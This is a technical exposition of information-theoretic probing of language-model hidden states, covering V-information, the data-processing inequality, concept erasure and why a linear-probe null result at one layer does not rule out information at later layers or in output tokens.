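A reader can also be limited by missing knowledge. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) gives an example in which an observer sees a count drawn from a Poisson distribution and has to predict a yes-or-no target. The probability of "yes" is a logistic function of the count minus the distribution's true mean. The observer knows this formula but not the mean, so it has to average over the mean's possible values. If somebody subtracts the true mean from the count first, the observer can apply the formula directly and predict better. Subtraction is reversible, so the Shannon information hasn't changed. A linear probe would gain nothing from this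 step, because it can learn the constant it needs in training.

### Which layers can raise what linear probes read

An affine layer computes t(x) = Ax + c. A linear probe on its output has the scores

W(Ax + c) + b = (WA)x + (Wc + b),

which are the scores of another linear probe on x. Linear probes are therefore closed under composition with affine maps, and no affine layer can raise their V-information. This holds when the layer changes the number of coordinates, provided that V means all linear probes of whichever size fits. If A is invertible, the argument also works in reverse, and V-information stays exactly the same.

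*LEACE* directly proves that an affine layer cannot raise the V-information of linear probes from zero. This V-information is zero exactly when every coordinate of the hidden state has zero covariance with every label indicator, a variable that is 1 for one label and 0 for the rest. An affine layer with matrix A multiplies the covariance matrix by A, so zero covariances stay zero. The same calculation shows that the layer reduces this V-information to zero exactly when A maps every difference between label means to zero.

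The closure argument doesn't depend on log loss, so it also covers accuracy and AUROC. This is useful because both can exceed chance even when V-information is zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that hidden states with equal label means can still have a linear score that ranks examples by label. In the earlier one-number example, where the state is 0 for the first label and −1 or occasionally 9 for the second, ranking by the negative of the state gives an AUROC of 0.9. An affine layer could not raise this AUROC, because every linear score on its output is also a linear score on its input.

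All of this assumes the full family of linear probes. Suppose the auditor limits the weights, as the sample-size bound requires, so that a probe on a one-number hidden state can have a weight no larger than 1. If the state is 0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, and the labels are equally common, the best probe gains only 0.07 bits. A layer that multiplies the state by 50 raises this to 0.99 bits. Probes that read a single neuron can also gain from an affine layer. If one neuron holds the target plus a lot of noise and another holds the same noise, a probe gains little from either alone. A layer that subtracts the second from the first removes the noise, so a probe can read the target from one neuron.

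Like ReLU, several other operations in a transformer are not affine. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Let s = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is 0 if the coins differ and otherwise 1 or −1. The vector (s, −s, 1, −1) is an affine function of the coins, so linear probes still get 0 bits about Y from it. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is √((s² + 1)/2). After normalisation, the third coordinate is therefore about 1.41 if the coins differ and 1 if they match, so a linear probe can recover the full bit from it. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) proves more generally that networks built only from linear layers and layer normalisation can classify a finite set of samples under any assignment of labels.

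Attention can compute the XOR of x₁ and x₂ by using x₁ to determine which position it mostly copies from. Suppose positions 1, 2 and 3 hold x₂, 1 − x₂ and x₁. Position 3 gives weight w > 1/2 to position 1 if x₁ = 0 and to position 2 if x₁ = 1, and gives the remaining 1 − w to the other of those two positions. The weighted average is then w when x₁ and x₂ differ and 1 − w when they match. A linear probe on all three positions gets no information about the XOR before this step and the full bit after it. If the attention weights were fixed, the step would be linear in the table of hidden states and could not raise the V-information of linear probes on the whole table. A probe on position 3 alone could still gain information, because attention would bring in values from the other positions.

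The last nonlinear operation is argmax, which picks the label with the highest score. Ravfogel and colleagues studied linear classifiers trained for another task on hidden states that had been guarded against linear probes for an attribute. The classifier's scores are an affine function of the hidden states, so a linear probe on the scores gains nothing, but the chosen label can reveal the attribute completely. Recode the coins as −1 and 1, and give a four-label classifier the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). A different label wins at each corner of the square. Two of the labels correspond to Y = 1, so a probe trained on the winning label alone can recover the full bit. Their theorem extends this to data divided into more regions, if the attribute is constant within each region.

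They also prove that a two-label classifier is safe, but only for a special family of probes whose predicted probability is always either δ or 1 − δ. Thresholding a linear score and then applying such a probe gives another member of the family, so this is a case of the repaired inequality. The result does not carry over to ordinary linear probes. A two-label linear classifier can output 1 exactly when both coins are 1, and its output is then the same as h, from which an ordinary probe gets 0.31 bits. The coins are not guarded against the special family, since a rule that answers "different" unless both coins are 1 is right three times out of four, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

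### Stacks of layers

Let X_j be the full table of hidden states at layer j, and let each later layer compute X_k = t_k(X_{k−1}). Applying the identity once for each layer between j and k gives

I_V(X_k → Y) = I_{V∘t_k∘…∘t_{j+1}}(X_j → Y).

A linear probe on layer 20 is equivalent to a probe on layer 12 made of the model's own layers 13 to 20, with their weights frozen, followed by one trainable affine map. If V is closed under composition with each of these layers, V-information cannot rise from layer 12 to layer 20, but this is no longer guaranteed if closure fails for even one of them. Each transformer layer contains nonlinear steps (attention, an MLP and usually normalisation), so for linear probes the guarantee normally fails at every layer.

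The families for successive layers need not contain one another, so V-information can fall as well as rise. Suppose a hidden state contains x₁ and Y, so that a linear probe can read Y. The next layer replaces Y with x₁ XOR Y, which is x₂. This restores the original pair of coins, and V-information drops from 1 bit to 0. The step is reversible, so the Shannon information is still 1 bit, and a further layer with the hidden unit h brings V-information back to 1 bit. An auditor who probed only the middle layer would find no information about Y, although linear probes recover Y perfectly from the layers before and after it.

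V-information cannot fall if V is contained in V∘t. This holds when a layer passes on an exact copy of its input alongside anything new, as the layer that produced (x₁, x₂, h) did, and V can ignore the additions. A transformer layer instead adds its result to the existing hidden state, so the old state may not survive. In the simplified equation h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′), for example, the hidden state becomes zero if the MLP outputs −h′.

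## Where the added information comes from

In the coin example, a hidden unit raised V-information from 0 bits to 1, but the coins already carried that bit, since the Shannon information was 1 bit throughout. A layer in a language model may also add information that its input lacks, because training has stored facts in the layer's weights. The difference matters to an auditor because a better probe can find information that is hard to extract from a hidden state, but not information that only a later layer adds.

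### Decryption

Xu and colleagues illustrate the rise in V-information with RSA, an encryption scheme in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but needs a private key to read it. Let X be an encrypted text, t the decryption function, and Y a label such as the text's topic. Someone who knows the public key and has unlimited computation can recover the plain text from the encrypted one, and can also encrypt the plain text again. Each text determines the other, so both carry the same Shannon information about Y. But if V is a family of ordinary language-processing predictors, which cannot decrypt,

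I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0.

As a small example, let the public key be the pair 33 and 3. Encryption cubes the message and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The private key is 7, so decryption raises the encrypted number to the seventh power and again keeps the remainder. Suppose the four messages below are equally common, and Y is 1 if the message is above 10.

| Message | Y | Encrypted message |
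|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 27 |
| 17 | 1 | 29 |
| 30 | 1 | 6 |

The encrypted messages have a mean of 17.5 for both labels, so linear probes get 0 bits from them. A linear probe with its boundary at 10 gets the full bit from the decrypted messages. The Shannon information is 1 bit in both cases.

The public key also determines the private key. Factoring 33 gives 3 × 11, and multiplying 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 gives 20. The private key is 7, the number below 20 whose product with the public exponent, 3, leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 20. Factoring a number hundreds of digits long takes far more computation than any language-processing predictor has.

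Hewitt and colleagues explain that Shannon information includes whatever a reader could extract with unlimited work, including breaking the code, whereas the decryption function does that work in advance. In their second example, which involves no secret, every distinct sentence gets its own integer. The integer carries as much Shannon information about any property of the sentence as BERT's hidden states do, but the hidden states are far more useful.

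### "Created" or "made more usable"

Researchers disagree on how to describe the added information. Xu and colleagues write that computation can "create usable information", and *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI in physics, also describes V-information as "created". Zhang and colleagues write that a feature computed from the input creates no new information and "can only make existing information more usable", so computing it doesn't violate the data-processing inequality.

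The same mathematics supports both descriptions. Processing can raise V-information, so it can create usable information. But for softmax probes, it cannot raise V-information above the Shannon information that X already carried, so in that sense it only makes existing information usable. The description by Zhang and colleagues holds only for softmax probes, or for another family that can match the label frequencies. With the narrow normal distributions described earlier, V-information far exceeded Shannon information, so most of it was not existing information in Shannon's sense.

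Both descriptions also assume that t is a fixed function, chosen independently of Y.

### Does the function bring information with it?

The blogger lydianottingham questions this assumption, though with high uncertainty, and argues that information "sneaks into the equation" when someone selects the processing function. Decryption requires knowing how to decrypt, and a network learns its layers from far more data than the inputs in the equations. The blogger concludes that Xu and colleagues treat the processing function as given, although learning it is the hardest part.

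This explanation doesn't work for the coins. Adding the hidden unit h lets a linear probe read all sixteen yes-or-no functions of the two coins, including whether they differ, so the unit contains no information about which function is the target. The probe learns that from its labelled examples. The layer doesn't need to be trained, either. A sufficiently wide layer of ReLUs with random weights, drawn without reference to any target, also lets linear probes read any function of a finite set of inputs.

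In the RSA example, the decryption function supplies the private key. Suppose we add to V every predictor that decrypts with the key and then applies a member of V. The enlarged family gets the full bit from the encrypted messages in the table, so decrypting them first no longer raises its V-information. The key saves the reader computation but adds no Shannon information, because the public key determines it. At least for the simple form of RSA used here, a reader who knows the public key and tries out decryptions by brute force can recognise the right one by encrypting each candidate and comparing the result with the encrypted text. The post's claim that such a reader needs outside data about the language therefore doesn't hold in this case.

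With a different cipher, the objection is correct. Let the message M and a secret key S be independent fair coin flips, coded as 0 and 1, and let the encrypted message be C = M XOR S. C is independent of M, so even an unlimited reader gets 0 bits about M from it. Someone who has S can compute C XOR S = M, which raises the Shannon information about M from 0 bits to 1. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which requires the processing to depend on M only through C. Here the processing also uses S, and S and C together determine M.

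Algorithmic information theory counts the information in a function explicitly. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, cite the rule

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant. Processing can thus raise complexity by at most about the length of the function's own program. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a related theorem under the name "No information ex nihilo": no algorithm, even a randomised one, can reliably create an object that shares a lot of algorithmic information with a given string. Both results ignore running time. They therefore treat RSA's private key as almost free for anyone who has the public key, since a short but slow program can compute it.

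### Weights as a source

A trained language model can resemble the cipher with the independent key. Suppose the makers of a dataset toss a fair coin, with result Y, to decide whether an invented author was born in Oslo or Lima, and then train a model on text that gives the chosen city. A user later asks the model where the author was born. The question is the same for both cities, so it contains no information about Y. Suppose also that layers 1 to 12 process the question in the same way for both cities, but layer 13 adds a vector to the hidden state if the training text said Lima. The Shannon information about Y is then 0 bits at layer 12 and 1 bit at layer 13.

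The classical inequality does not apply here, because layer 13's output depends on Y through its weights as well as its input. Write θ for the weights of layer j + 1. The input and the weights together determine the output, so we can apply the inequality to the pair and then use the chain rule:

I(Y; X_{j+1}) ≤ I(Y; X_j, θ) = I(Y; X_j) + I(Y; θ | X_j).

The layer can therefore add at most the information its weights provide about Y once the hidden states are known. An auditor cannot replace this quantity with I(Y; θ), the information about Y in the weights alone. For example, if the hidden state holds C and the weights hold S, each alone carries 0 bits about M, but the next layer can combine them to output M.

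*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) derives a computable upper bound on how much a network's weights reveal about the training data, under assumptions about how the weights are distributed. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) distinguishes information in the weights, which are functions of past data, from information in the activations, which are functions of unseen data. If training has access to a fact Y only through the training text, the data-processing inequality applies to training itself, so the weights can't carry more Shannon information about Y than the text does. If the text is independent of Y, so are the weights, and no layer can add information about Y.

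*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows by construction how an MLP can store facts. The MLP has three hidden units for every possible subject-attribute pair, and the facts determine their weights. Its input is the sum of one vector for the subject and one for the relation, such as "birthplace". The correct attribute gets the highest score for every stored fact. Two such MLPs that store different birthplaces for the same author would give different outputs for the same input.

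Real layers may combine storage of this kind with ordinary processing. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives the example of the name Michael Jordan. An MLP can combine features of the two words into one feature for the person. It can also retrieve facts about him from its weights, such as that he plays basketball, and add them to the hidden state.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced how two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, retrieve facts. With prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they copied the hidden state at the name's position from one layer into all later layers, and looked for the earliest source layer for which the model still answered "German". To test which earlier layers mattered, they passed the name's state directly from one selected layer to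 the next, and filled the layers in between with states from a run on Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". For most facts, retrieval needed several layers, often not adjacent, and was complete by the early or middle part of the network. Most facts also had at least one alternative route through other layers, which was deeper and longer than the usual one.

This shows which layers are needed for an answer, but not what each contributes. Hochman and colleagues note that a layer on the route may extract part of the answer from the weights, prepare the hidden state for extraction, or convert an extracted value into a form the model can decode.

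### When the facts are fixed

The birthplace example treats Y as uncertain because a coin toss decided what the training text said. An auditor can instead hold the model and all the facts fixed and let only the question vary. The weights are then constants, and the classical inequality applies to every layer. But the inequality doesn't help the auditor, because every layer that still identifies the question has all the Shannon information about the answer, as explained earlier.

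Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different inputs produce different hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for standard transformers that generate text from left to right. If the activation function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so is the network as a function of its weights. For any two different prompts, the weights that give both the same last-token state therefore either fill the whole weight space or have zero volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the prompts different states. Randomly drawn weights thus avoid such collisions with probability 1, and the paper proves that gradient descent with step sizes below 1 almost surely doesn't introduce them.

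The theorem covers GELU, a common smooth activation function, but not ReLU, which has a kink. Identical vectors for two vocabulary items or coarse rounding of the network's numbers can also cause collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. They also recovered exact prompts from the hidden states of one layer by trying vocabulary items at each position until the resulting state matched. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

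The theorem holds at random initialisation, so even an untrained network has complete Shannon information about every answer. The unrestricted reader, not the network, supplies the answers. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe provides insight into language but not into the representations.

An auditor can keep the probe from supplying the answers itself by testing it on facts that were not in its training set, as Reisizadeh and colleagues did. If the answers were assigned at random, the probe can't infer a new one from the question alone, so reliable success must come from information that the model's weights contributed.

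### Re-encoding and adding

A layer can therefore make a fact readable in two ways. It can re-encode information that its input already carries about the fact, as the hidden unit does for the coins, or it can add information from its weights, as layer 13 does in the birthplace example. A single layer may do both.

A later layer can re-encode a fact already present at layer 12 or add the fact from its own weights. Knowledge audits have to cover both cases, because someone who asks the model a question gets the answer either way, but the cases need different tests. If a later layer only re-encodes the fact, a more powerful probe at layer 12 may find it. If layer 13 adds the fact, even an unlimited probe at layer 12 finds nothing, so the auditor must also examine the weights of the later layers or run those layers and probe their outputs.

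Unlearning can itself make the weights depend on the fact. Methods that raise the model's loss on a forget set use the correct answers to do so. If training pushes the probability of the correct answer below that of every wrong one, a reader who knows this can find the correct answer by choosing the least likely candidate.

### Bayesian mutual information

V-information assumes that the reader has found the best predictor in V. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Tiago Pimentel and Ryan Cotterell instead measure what a reader gains after seeing a particular dataset d. The reader starts with prior probabilities for the parameters of its predictors, updates them on d, and predicts with the resulting average, p_d. Its Bayesian mutual information is

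I_d(X → Y) = E[−log₂ p_d(Y)] − E[−log₂ p_d(Y | X)].

The averages E are taken over the true distribution, so unjustified confidence worsens the reader's average score. The result can be negative, for example if the reader initially believes that two independent coins tend to match.

Pimentel and Cotterell use the earlier example of a Poisson count to prove that Bayesian mutual information violates the data-processing inequality. In that example, the probability of "yes" is a logistic function of the count minus the true mean. Suppose the true mean is 10, but the reader considers 10 and 14 equally likely. At a count of 12, the probability of "yes" is 0.88 if the mean is 10 and 0.12 if it is 14, so the reader predicts the average, 0.5. If somebody subtracts the true mean from the count and gives the reader the result, 2, the reader correctly predicts 0.88.

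lydianottingham's objection is right about this example, since the subtraction uses a number that the reader doesn't know. The reader lacks knowledge rather than computation, so the example resembles a layer that adds a stored fact more than it resembles RSA.

More data can supply that knowledge. Under regularity conditions, Bayesian mutual information converges to Shannon information as the dataset grows, if the prior allows the true distribution. If the prior excludes it, Bayesian mutual information converges to V-information, where V is the set of predictors with positive prior probability. A reader limited to linear probes would eventually learn the Poisson mean but never learn to predict whether two coins differ.

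Bayesian mutual information thus depends on how much data the reader has seen, while V-information does not. Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes in four languages, using anywhere from one example to an entire annotated corpus. With little data, the probes overfitted to the hidden states of BERT and similar models, so those states provided negative information about grammatical dependencies. The simpler vectors of fastText already provided positive information. For parts of speech, the information from random word vectors slowly approached that from fastText as the data grew, most clearly in English. This is expected, since both kinds of vector identify the word.

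### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues drop the target and ask what a reader with limited time can learn from the data X as a whole. They consider every program P that can compute its probabilities and draw samples within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)].

|P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is its average log loss on the data. For the chosen program, they call the length the epiplexity of the data and the loss its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that the reader can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

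Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity can both rise under a fixed function. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from random bits. If it stretches 256 bits to a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is still 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million. Its epiplexity is close to zero because there is hardly any structure that a fast program could learn. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

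Other functions create structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a row of 64 binary cells. The rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Rule 15 produced little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. The results of rule 30 looked random to the models, with high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produced both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. The rules are about equally short, so the difference came from the computation rather than from facts stored in the function.

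"Creating information" can therefore mean opposite things in the two theories. Encrypting a text with a cipher whose output looks random raises the text's time-bounded entropy but lowers the V-information it carries about its topic.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the word epiplexity differently, to mean the Shannon information that an agent's internal state carries about the hidden structure of its environment. This is closer to the information in a model's weights. If that structure is inaccessible, the paper reports the compute-bounded measure instead.

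Finzi and colleagues identify two further differences between epiplexity and V-information. V-entropy can limit how long a predictor runs, but it ignores the time needed to find the predictor, so the best member of V may be one that no feasible training would reach. It also measures only what remains unpredictable, whereas epiplexity measures how much the predictor has to contain to make the rest predictable. In a version of epiplexity for predicting labels from encrypted messages, a fast program may include the private key, but the key adds to its length. If the key takes 2,000 bits and decryption saves one bit of loss per message, including the key reduces the total of program length and loss only after more than 2,000 messages, plus enough to offset the length of the decryption routine. V-information ignores the key's length, so whether the key can be used depends only on whether V contains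 the decrypting predictors.

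## What a null result at one layer proves about later layers

An auditor finds nothing at layer 12 of 32 and concludes that layers 13 to 32 hold nothing either. For a family V of probes, a tolerance ε and a layer k, the argument is:

1. No probe in V gains more than ε bits about Y from the hidden states at layer k.
2. Every later layer is a fixed function of the hidden states at layer k.
3. Therefore, no probe in V gains more than ε bits about Y from any later layer.

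### The missing premise

If V contains every predictor, the argument is valid. Premise 1 then limits the Shannon information at layer k to ε bits, and the data-processing inequality extends that limit to every later layer. The limit also holds for several of these layers read together. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, proves that a set of layers carries exactly as much Shannon information about a target as the earliest layer in the set, because the earliest layer determines all the others.

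If V is the family of linear probes, both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Linear probes gain nothing from the two coins, but they gain the full bit once the next layer adds its hidden unit. The argument therefore needs a further premise about V.

To state it, let W be the set of readers that the certificate should cover at later layers, and let T_j be the function that layers k + 1 to j compute together. The missing premise is that V contains f∘T_j for every reader f in W and every layer j after k. In other words, V must contain every allowed reader placed after the remaining layers. Then

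I_W(X_j → Y) = I_{W∘T_j}(X_k → Y) ≤ I_V(X_k → Y) ≤ ε.

The equality comes from treating the layers as part of the probe. The next step holds because V contains W∘T_j, as long as both families can match the label frequencies, as softmax probes can. If V contains only approximations of these combined probes, with an average loss up to ε′ higher, the limit becomes ε + ε′. Van Rooyen's general theorem has the same structure. It allows a different set of rules at each stage, and requires only that the earlier set contain every rule that applies the processing and then a rule from the later set.

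This premise is demanding. If the auditor wants to rule out linear probes at every later layer, V must contain every stretch of the model's frozen layers that starts at layer 13 and ends at or before layer 32, followed by any affine map. Testing these readers on layer 12 means running the model onward and fitting linear probes to layers 13 to 32, so the auditor saves no work by staying at layer 12.

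The auditor needs a family V that contains the model's later layers but no readers with the answers stored in their weights, and widening V to meet the first requirement tends to violate the second. For example, the set of all 20-layer transformers with trainable weights, each followed by an affine map, contains the model's own later layers. It also contains the shorter stretches, because a transformer layer whose added terms are all zero passes its input on unchanged. But when the facts are fixed, a large enough transformer can recognise each question in the forget set from the hidden states and output an answer stored in its own weights. Premise 1 would then be false for every model, including one whose training data never contained the facts.

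Frozen layers have an advantage as readers because they include whatever facts the weights of layers 13 to 32 store. If the auditor holds the model fixed and varies the question, a true null for these readers covers both facts that a later layer adds and facts that it re-encodes.

### What a later success shows

Suppose linear probes find no information about Y at layer 12, but a linear probe at layer 20 gains 0.4 bits on a large held-out set. These results are compatible, because layers 13 to 20 followed by the layer 20 probe form a nonlinear probe of layer 12, which also gains 0.4 bits. A larger class of probes could therefore have succeeded at layer 12. Because a softmax probe cannot gain more than the Shannon information, layer 12 must carry at least 0.4 bits of Shannon information about Y. The result at layer 20 therefore refutes the claim that layer 12 carries no information about Y,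 but not the claim that linear probes cannot read Y there.

This reasoning relies on premise 2. It fails in the birthplace example, where layer 12 carries no information about Y and layer 13 adds the fact from its weights.

If V does contain the function that runs layers 13 to 20 and then applies the successful probe, V-information at layer 12 is at least 0.4 bits, so the auditor failed to find a probe that exists in V during training. Auditors who use nonlinear probes can check for this failure. If a simple probe at a later layer beats a richer probe at an earlier one, and the richer family contains the function that runs the layers in between and then applies the simple probe, training failed at the earlier layer.

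Failure at a later layer has no such implication for earlier ones, because V-information can also fall from one layer to the next.

### Null results at every layer

Since a linear null at one layer does not guarantee one at the next, the auditor could probe all 32 layers. *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, a method that produces linear nulls at every layer. It fits an affine map that erases the concept from the first layer's hidden states, feeds the edited states to the next layer, fits a new map there, and repeats this through the last layer. One erasure would be enough if a linear null at one layer guaranteed nulls at all later layers. Linear probes fail by construction on the data used to fit the maps, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that this failure is therefore no evidence about new data.

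If the nulls at all 32 layers were true, no linear probe on any single layer could recover the information, but a nonlinear reader still might. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that a nonlinear probe can easily recover an attribute after linear erasure. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained under scrubbing would learn to encode the attribute in a completely nonlinear way. It also conjectures that no edit can block all nonlinear readers without damaging the hidden states, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

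The argmax that selects a model's output token is also nonlinear. A linear layer on top of erased states, such as a language model's output matrix, cannot recover the concept in its scores because it is linear, but this reasoning does not extend to the argmax that follows. Ravfogel and colleagues describe how earlier work on concept erasure overlooked this. They prove one theorem about classifiers with two labels and another about classifiers with more.

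### Choosing between two labels

The two-label theorem uses the probe family V^δ mentioned earlier, whose members predict either δ or 1 − δ (here 0.9 or 0.1) depending on the sign of a linear score. Let C be the label that a two-label linear classifier chooses for some other task, such as telling surgeons from teachers. By the theorem, if X has less than ε bits of V^δ-information about Y, so does C.

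C has only two values, so a probe in V^δ that sees only C has four options. It can predict 0.9 for both values of C, predict 0.1 for both, predict 0.9 for C = 1 and 0.1 for C = 0, or do the reverse. A probe in V^δ that sees X can match each of these:

- For a constant prediction, it sets its weights to zero and gives its added constant the right sign.
- To follow C, it copies the classifier's weights and constant.
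- To reverse C, it copies them with their signs flipped.

V^δ is therefore closed under composition with every two-label linear classifier, and the repaired inequality applies. The proof assumes that no hidden state lies exactly on the classifier's boundary.

The assumption that X is guarded against V^δ is stronger than it looks. All predictions in V^δ are equally confident, so their average log loss depends only on how often they are right. Let A be the accuracy of the best linear rule, A₀ the accuracy of the best constant guess, and p the larger of δ and 1 − δ. Then

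I_{V^δ}(X → Y) = (A − A₀) log₂(p / (1 − p)).

With δ = 0.9, each percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.03 bits, so guardedness against V^δ limits accuracy. Zero V-information for ordinary linear probes does not guarantee this limit.

In the earlier one-number example, with states 0, −1 and 9, ordinary linear probes get exactly 0 bits about Y, but the label from a two-label classifier with its boundary at −1/2 carries about 0.76 bits. *LEACE* proves that after exact linear erasure, every linear score has the same average for each value of the erased attribute. The scores can still exceed a cutoff more often for one value than for another.

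Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a result directly about accuracy. Suppose the two values of Y are equally common, and no linear rule predicts Y from X with accuracy above 1/2 + ε. Then for any two-label linear classifier on X, the rate at which it chooses a given label differs by at most 2ε between the two values of Y. If the difference were larger, guessing Y from the chosen label would be a linear rule on X with accuracy above 1/2 + ε.

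When a model must answer "yes" or "no" and always picks the token with the higher logit, its choice depends on the sign of the difference between the two logits. The choice is therefore a linear rule on the hidden state that the output matrix reads. If no linear rule on that state predicts Y with more than 51% accuracy, the model's rate of "yes" answers differs by at most 2 percentage points between the two values of Y.

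### Choosing among more labels

With four labels, the guarantee fails completely, as the coins recoded as −1 and 1 showed. They form four equally common clusters of hidden states, and Y is 1 if the two coordinates differ. If the classifier's weight vectors are α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), where α is any positive number, its scores are:

| Cluster | Y | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Chosen label |
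|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2α | 0 | −2α | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2α | 0 | −2α | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | −2α | 0 | 2α | 0 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −2α | 0 | 2α | 4 |

Each score averages 0 for both values of Y, so linear probes get 0 bits from the scores, as they do from the clusters. But the chosen label identifies the quadrant. Labels 2 and 4 occur only when Y = 1, so a linear probe on the label can recover the full bit.

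The softmax leaks Y even before the classifier chooses a label. With α = 1, each cluster's own label gets a probability of 0.78, the two neighbouring labels about 0.10 each, and the opposite label 0.01. Labels 2 and 4 together get 0.79 when Y = 1 and 0.21 when Y = 0. A linear probe on the four probabilities can use this difference to recover the full bit of Y. *LEACE* acknowledges the same leak when another classifier is stacked on the softmax probabilities. A single label sampled from these probabilities carries about 0.26 bits of information about Y, or about 0.96 bits with α = 3.

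The theorem for more than two labels generalises this example. Suppose flat boundaries through the origin divide the space of hidden states into regions, Y is constant within each region, and its two values are equally common. Then a linear probe can get almost 1 bit about Y from the label chosen by some softmax classifier with one label per region, however well the hidden states themselves are guarded against linear probes.

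The classifier uses a vector θ_k perpendicular to each boundary. Each region has a sign of +1 or −1 for each boundary, depending on which side it lies on. The weight vector for a region's label is α times the sum of the vectors θ_k, each multiplied by the region's sign for that boundary. For a point x in the region, that label's score is therefore α times the sum of |θ_k·x|. The label of any other region has the wrong sign for at least one boundary, so its score is lower. Raising α therefore brings the correct region's softmax probability as close to 1 as we like. A linear probe on the highest-scoring label then only has to learn which value of Y belongs to each region.

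The construction works whether or not the states are guarded, so a null result from a linear probe does not rule it out. In principle, the four clusters could pass unchanged through all 32 layers of a model whose output matrix contained the weight vectors above. Linear probes would not detect Y at any layer or in the logits, yet the first token would reveal it.

### How much guarded BERT states leaked

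Ravfogel and colleagues tested both theorems on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labelled by gender and profession. They took BERT's final hidden state for the marker at the start of each text and reduced it to 256 numbers. They then hid gender with the erasure method RLACE, which trains a linear probe to predict gender while adjusting a projection of the hidden states to make the probe fail. New linear probes trained on the result were at most 2% more accurate than always guessing the more common gender.

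For the two-label case, they drew 15 random pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and estimated V-information about gender from three sources on held-out biographies. The original hidden states gave high values for some choices of δ. The output of a two-label classifier trained to reveal gender gave lower values. They attribute the fact that these were not zero to RLACE not generalising perfectly. The outputs of classifiers trained to predict the profession revealed much less about gender. These results fit the two-label theorem, given that the erasure was only approximate.

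For the case with more labels, small networks were trained to recover gender through a softmax layer with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 entries. During testing, the layer passed on only the winning entry. With 4 to 8 entries, the winning entry alone carried almost all the information about gender.

The training searched for whichever labelling revealed the most, so the winning entries did not stand for professions. The experiment therefore shows that states that pass a linear audit can leak nearly everything through one choice among eight, but not that an ordinary profession classifier would leak this much. Likewise, a language model's output matrix is trained on text, and may or may not divide the hidden states in a way that reveals a given Y.

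### Logits and tokens

A linear null result at the last layer also holds for the logits, but not necessarily for the chosen token. Many transformers normalise the last hidden state before multiplying it by the output matrix, and in those models the result holds for the logits only if the probes read the normalised state.

The auditor can run the model on many inputs and count how often each token appears with each value of Y. These counts measure how much the token leaks about Y without a probe, and collecting them is feasible if only a few tokens are common. They cover only one token, however, and longer text involves further computation.

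### Reading several positions together

Premise 2 requires the full table of hidden states at layer k, but auditors often probe one position at a time. Suppose position 1 holds x₁ and position 2 holds x₂. Each coin is independent of whether the two differ, so even an unlimited reader gets 0 bits from either position alone. Attention can combine the two coin values at one position in the next layer, where a probe may find the full bit. The auditor's argument therefore fails for single-position probes, even with Shannon information.

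Linear probes are an exception if the nulls are exact, meaning that every coordinate of the hidden state has zero covariance with every label indicator. If this holds at each position separately, it also holds for the concatenation of all positions, because concatenating adds no new coordinates. A linear probe of the concatenated vector therefore fails too, and the same applies to concatenated layers. A nonlinear probe of the concatenated vector may still succeed.

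Approximate nulls don't combine in this way. Suppose each of 1,000 positions holds a noisy copy of a fair coin flip Y, and each copy independently agrees with Y 55% of the time. A probe on any single position gains about 0.007 bits, which is within a tolerance of 0.01 bits. A linear probe that adds up all the copies is right about 99.9% of the time and can gain more than 0.99 bits. An attention head with equal weights would put the average of the copies into a single hidden state, and a probe could read Y from that state alone. A tolerance for each position therefore doesn't limit what the whole table reveals.

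Some targets depend on relations between positions, such as the syntax tree that links the words of a sentence. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) that a probe should have the same form as the component whose access to information it measures. Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that process several tokens together, so the paper's probe is an attention head with newly trained weights. The probability it gives a tree is the product of the attention weights along the tree's edges, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

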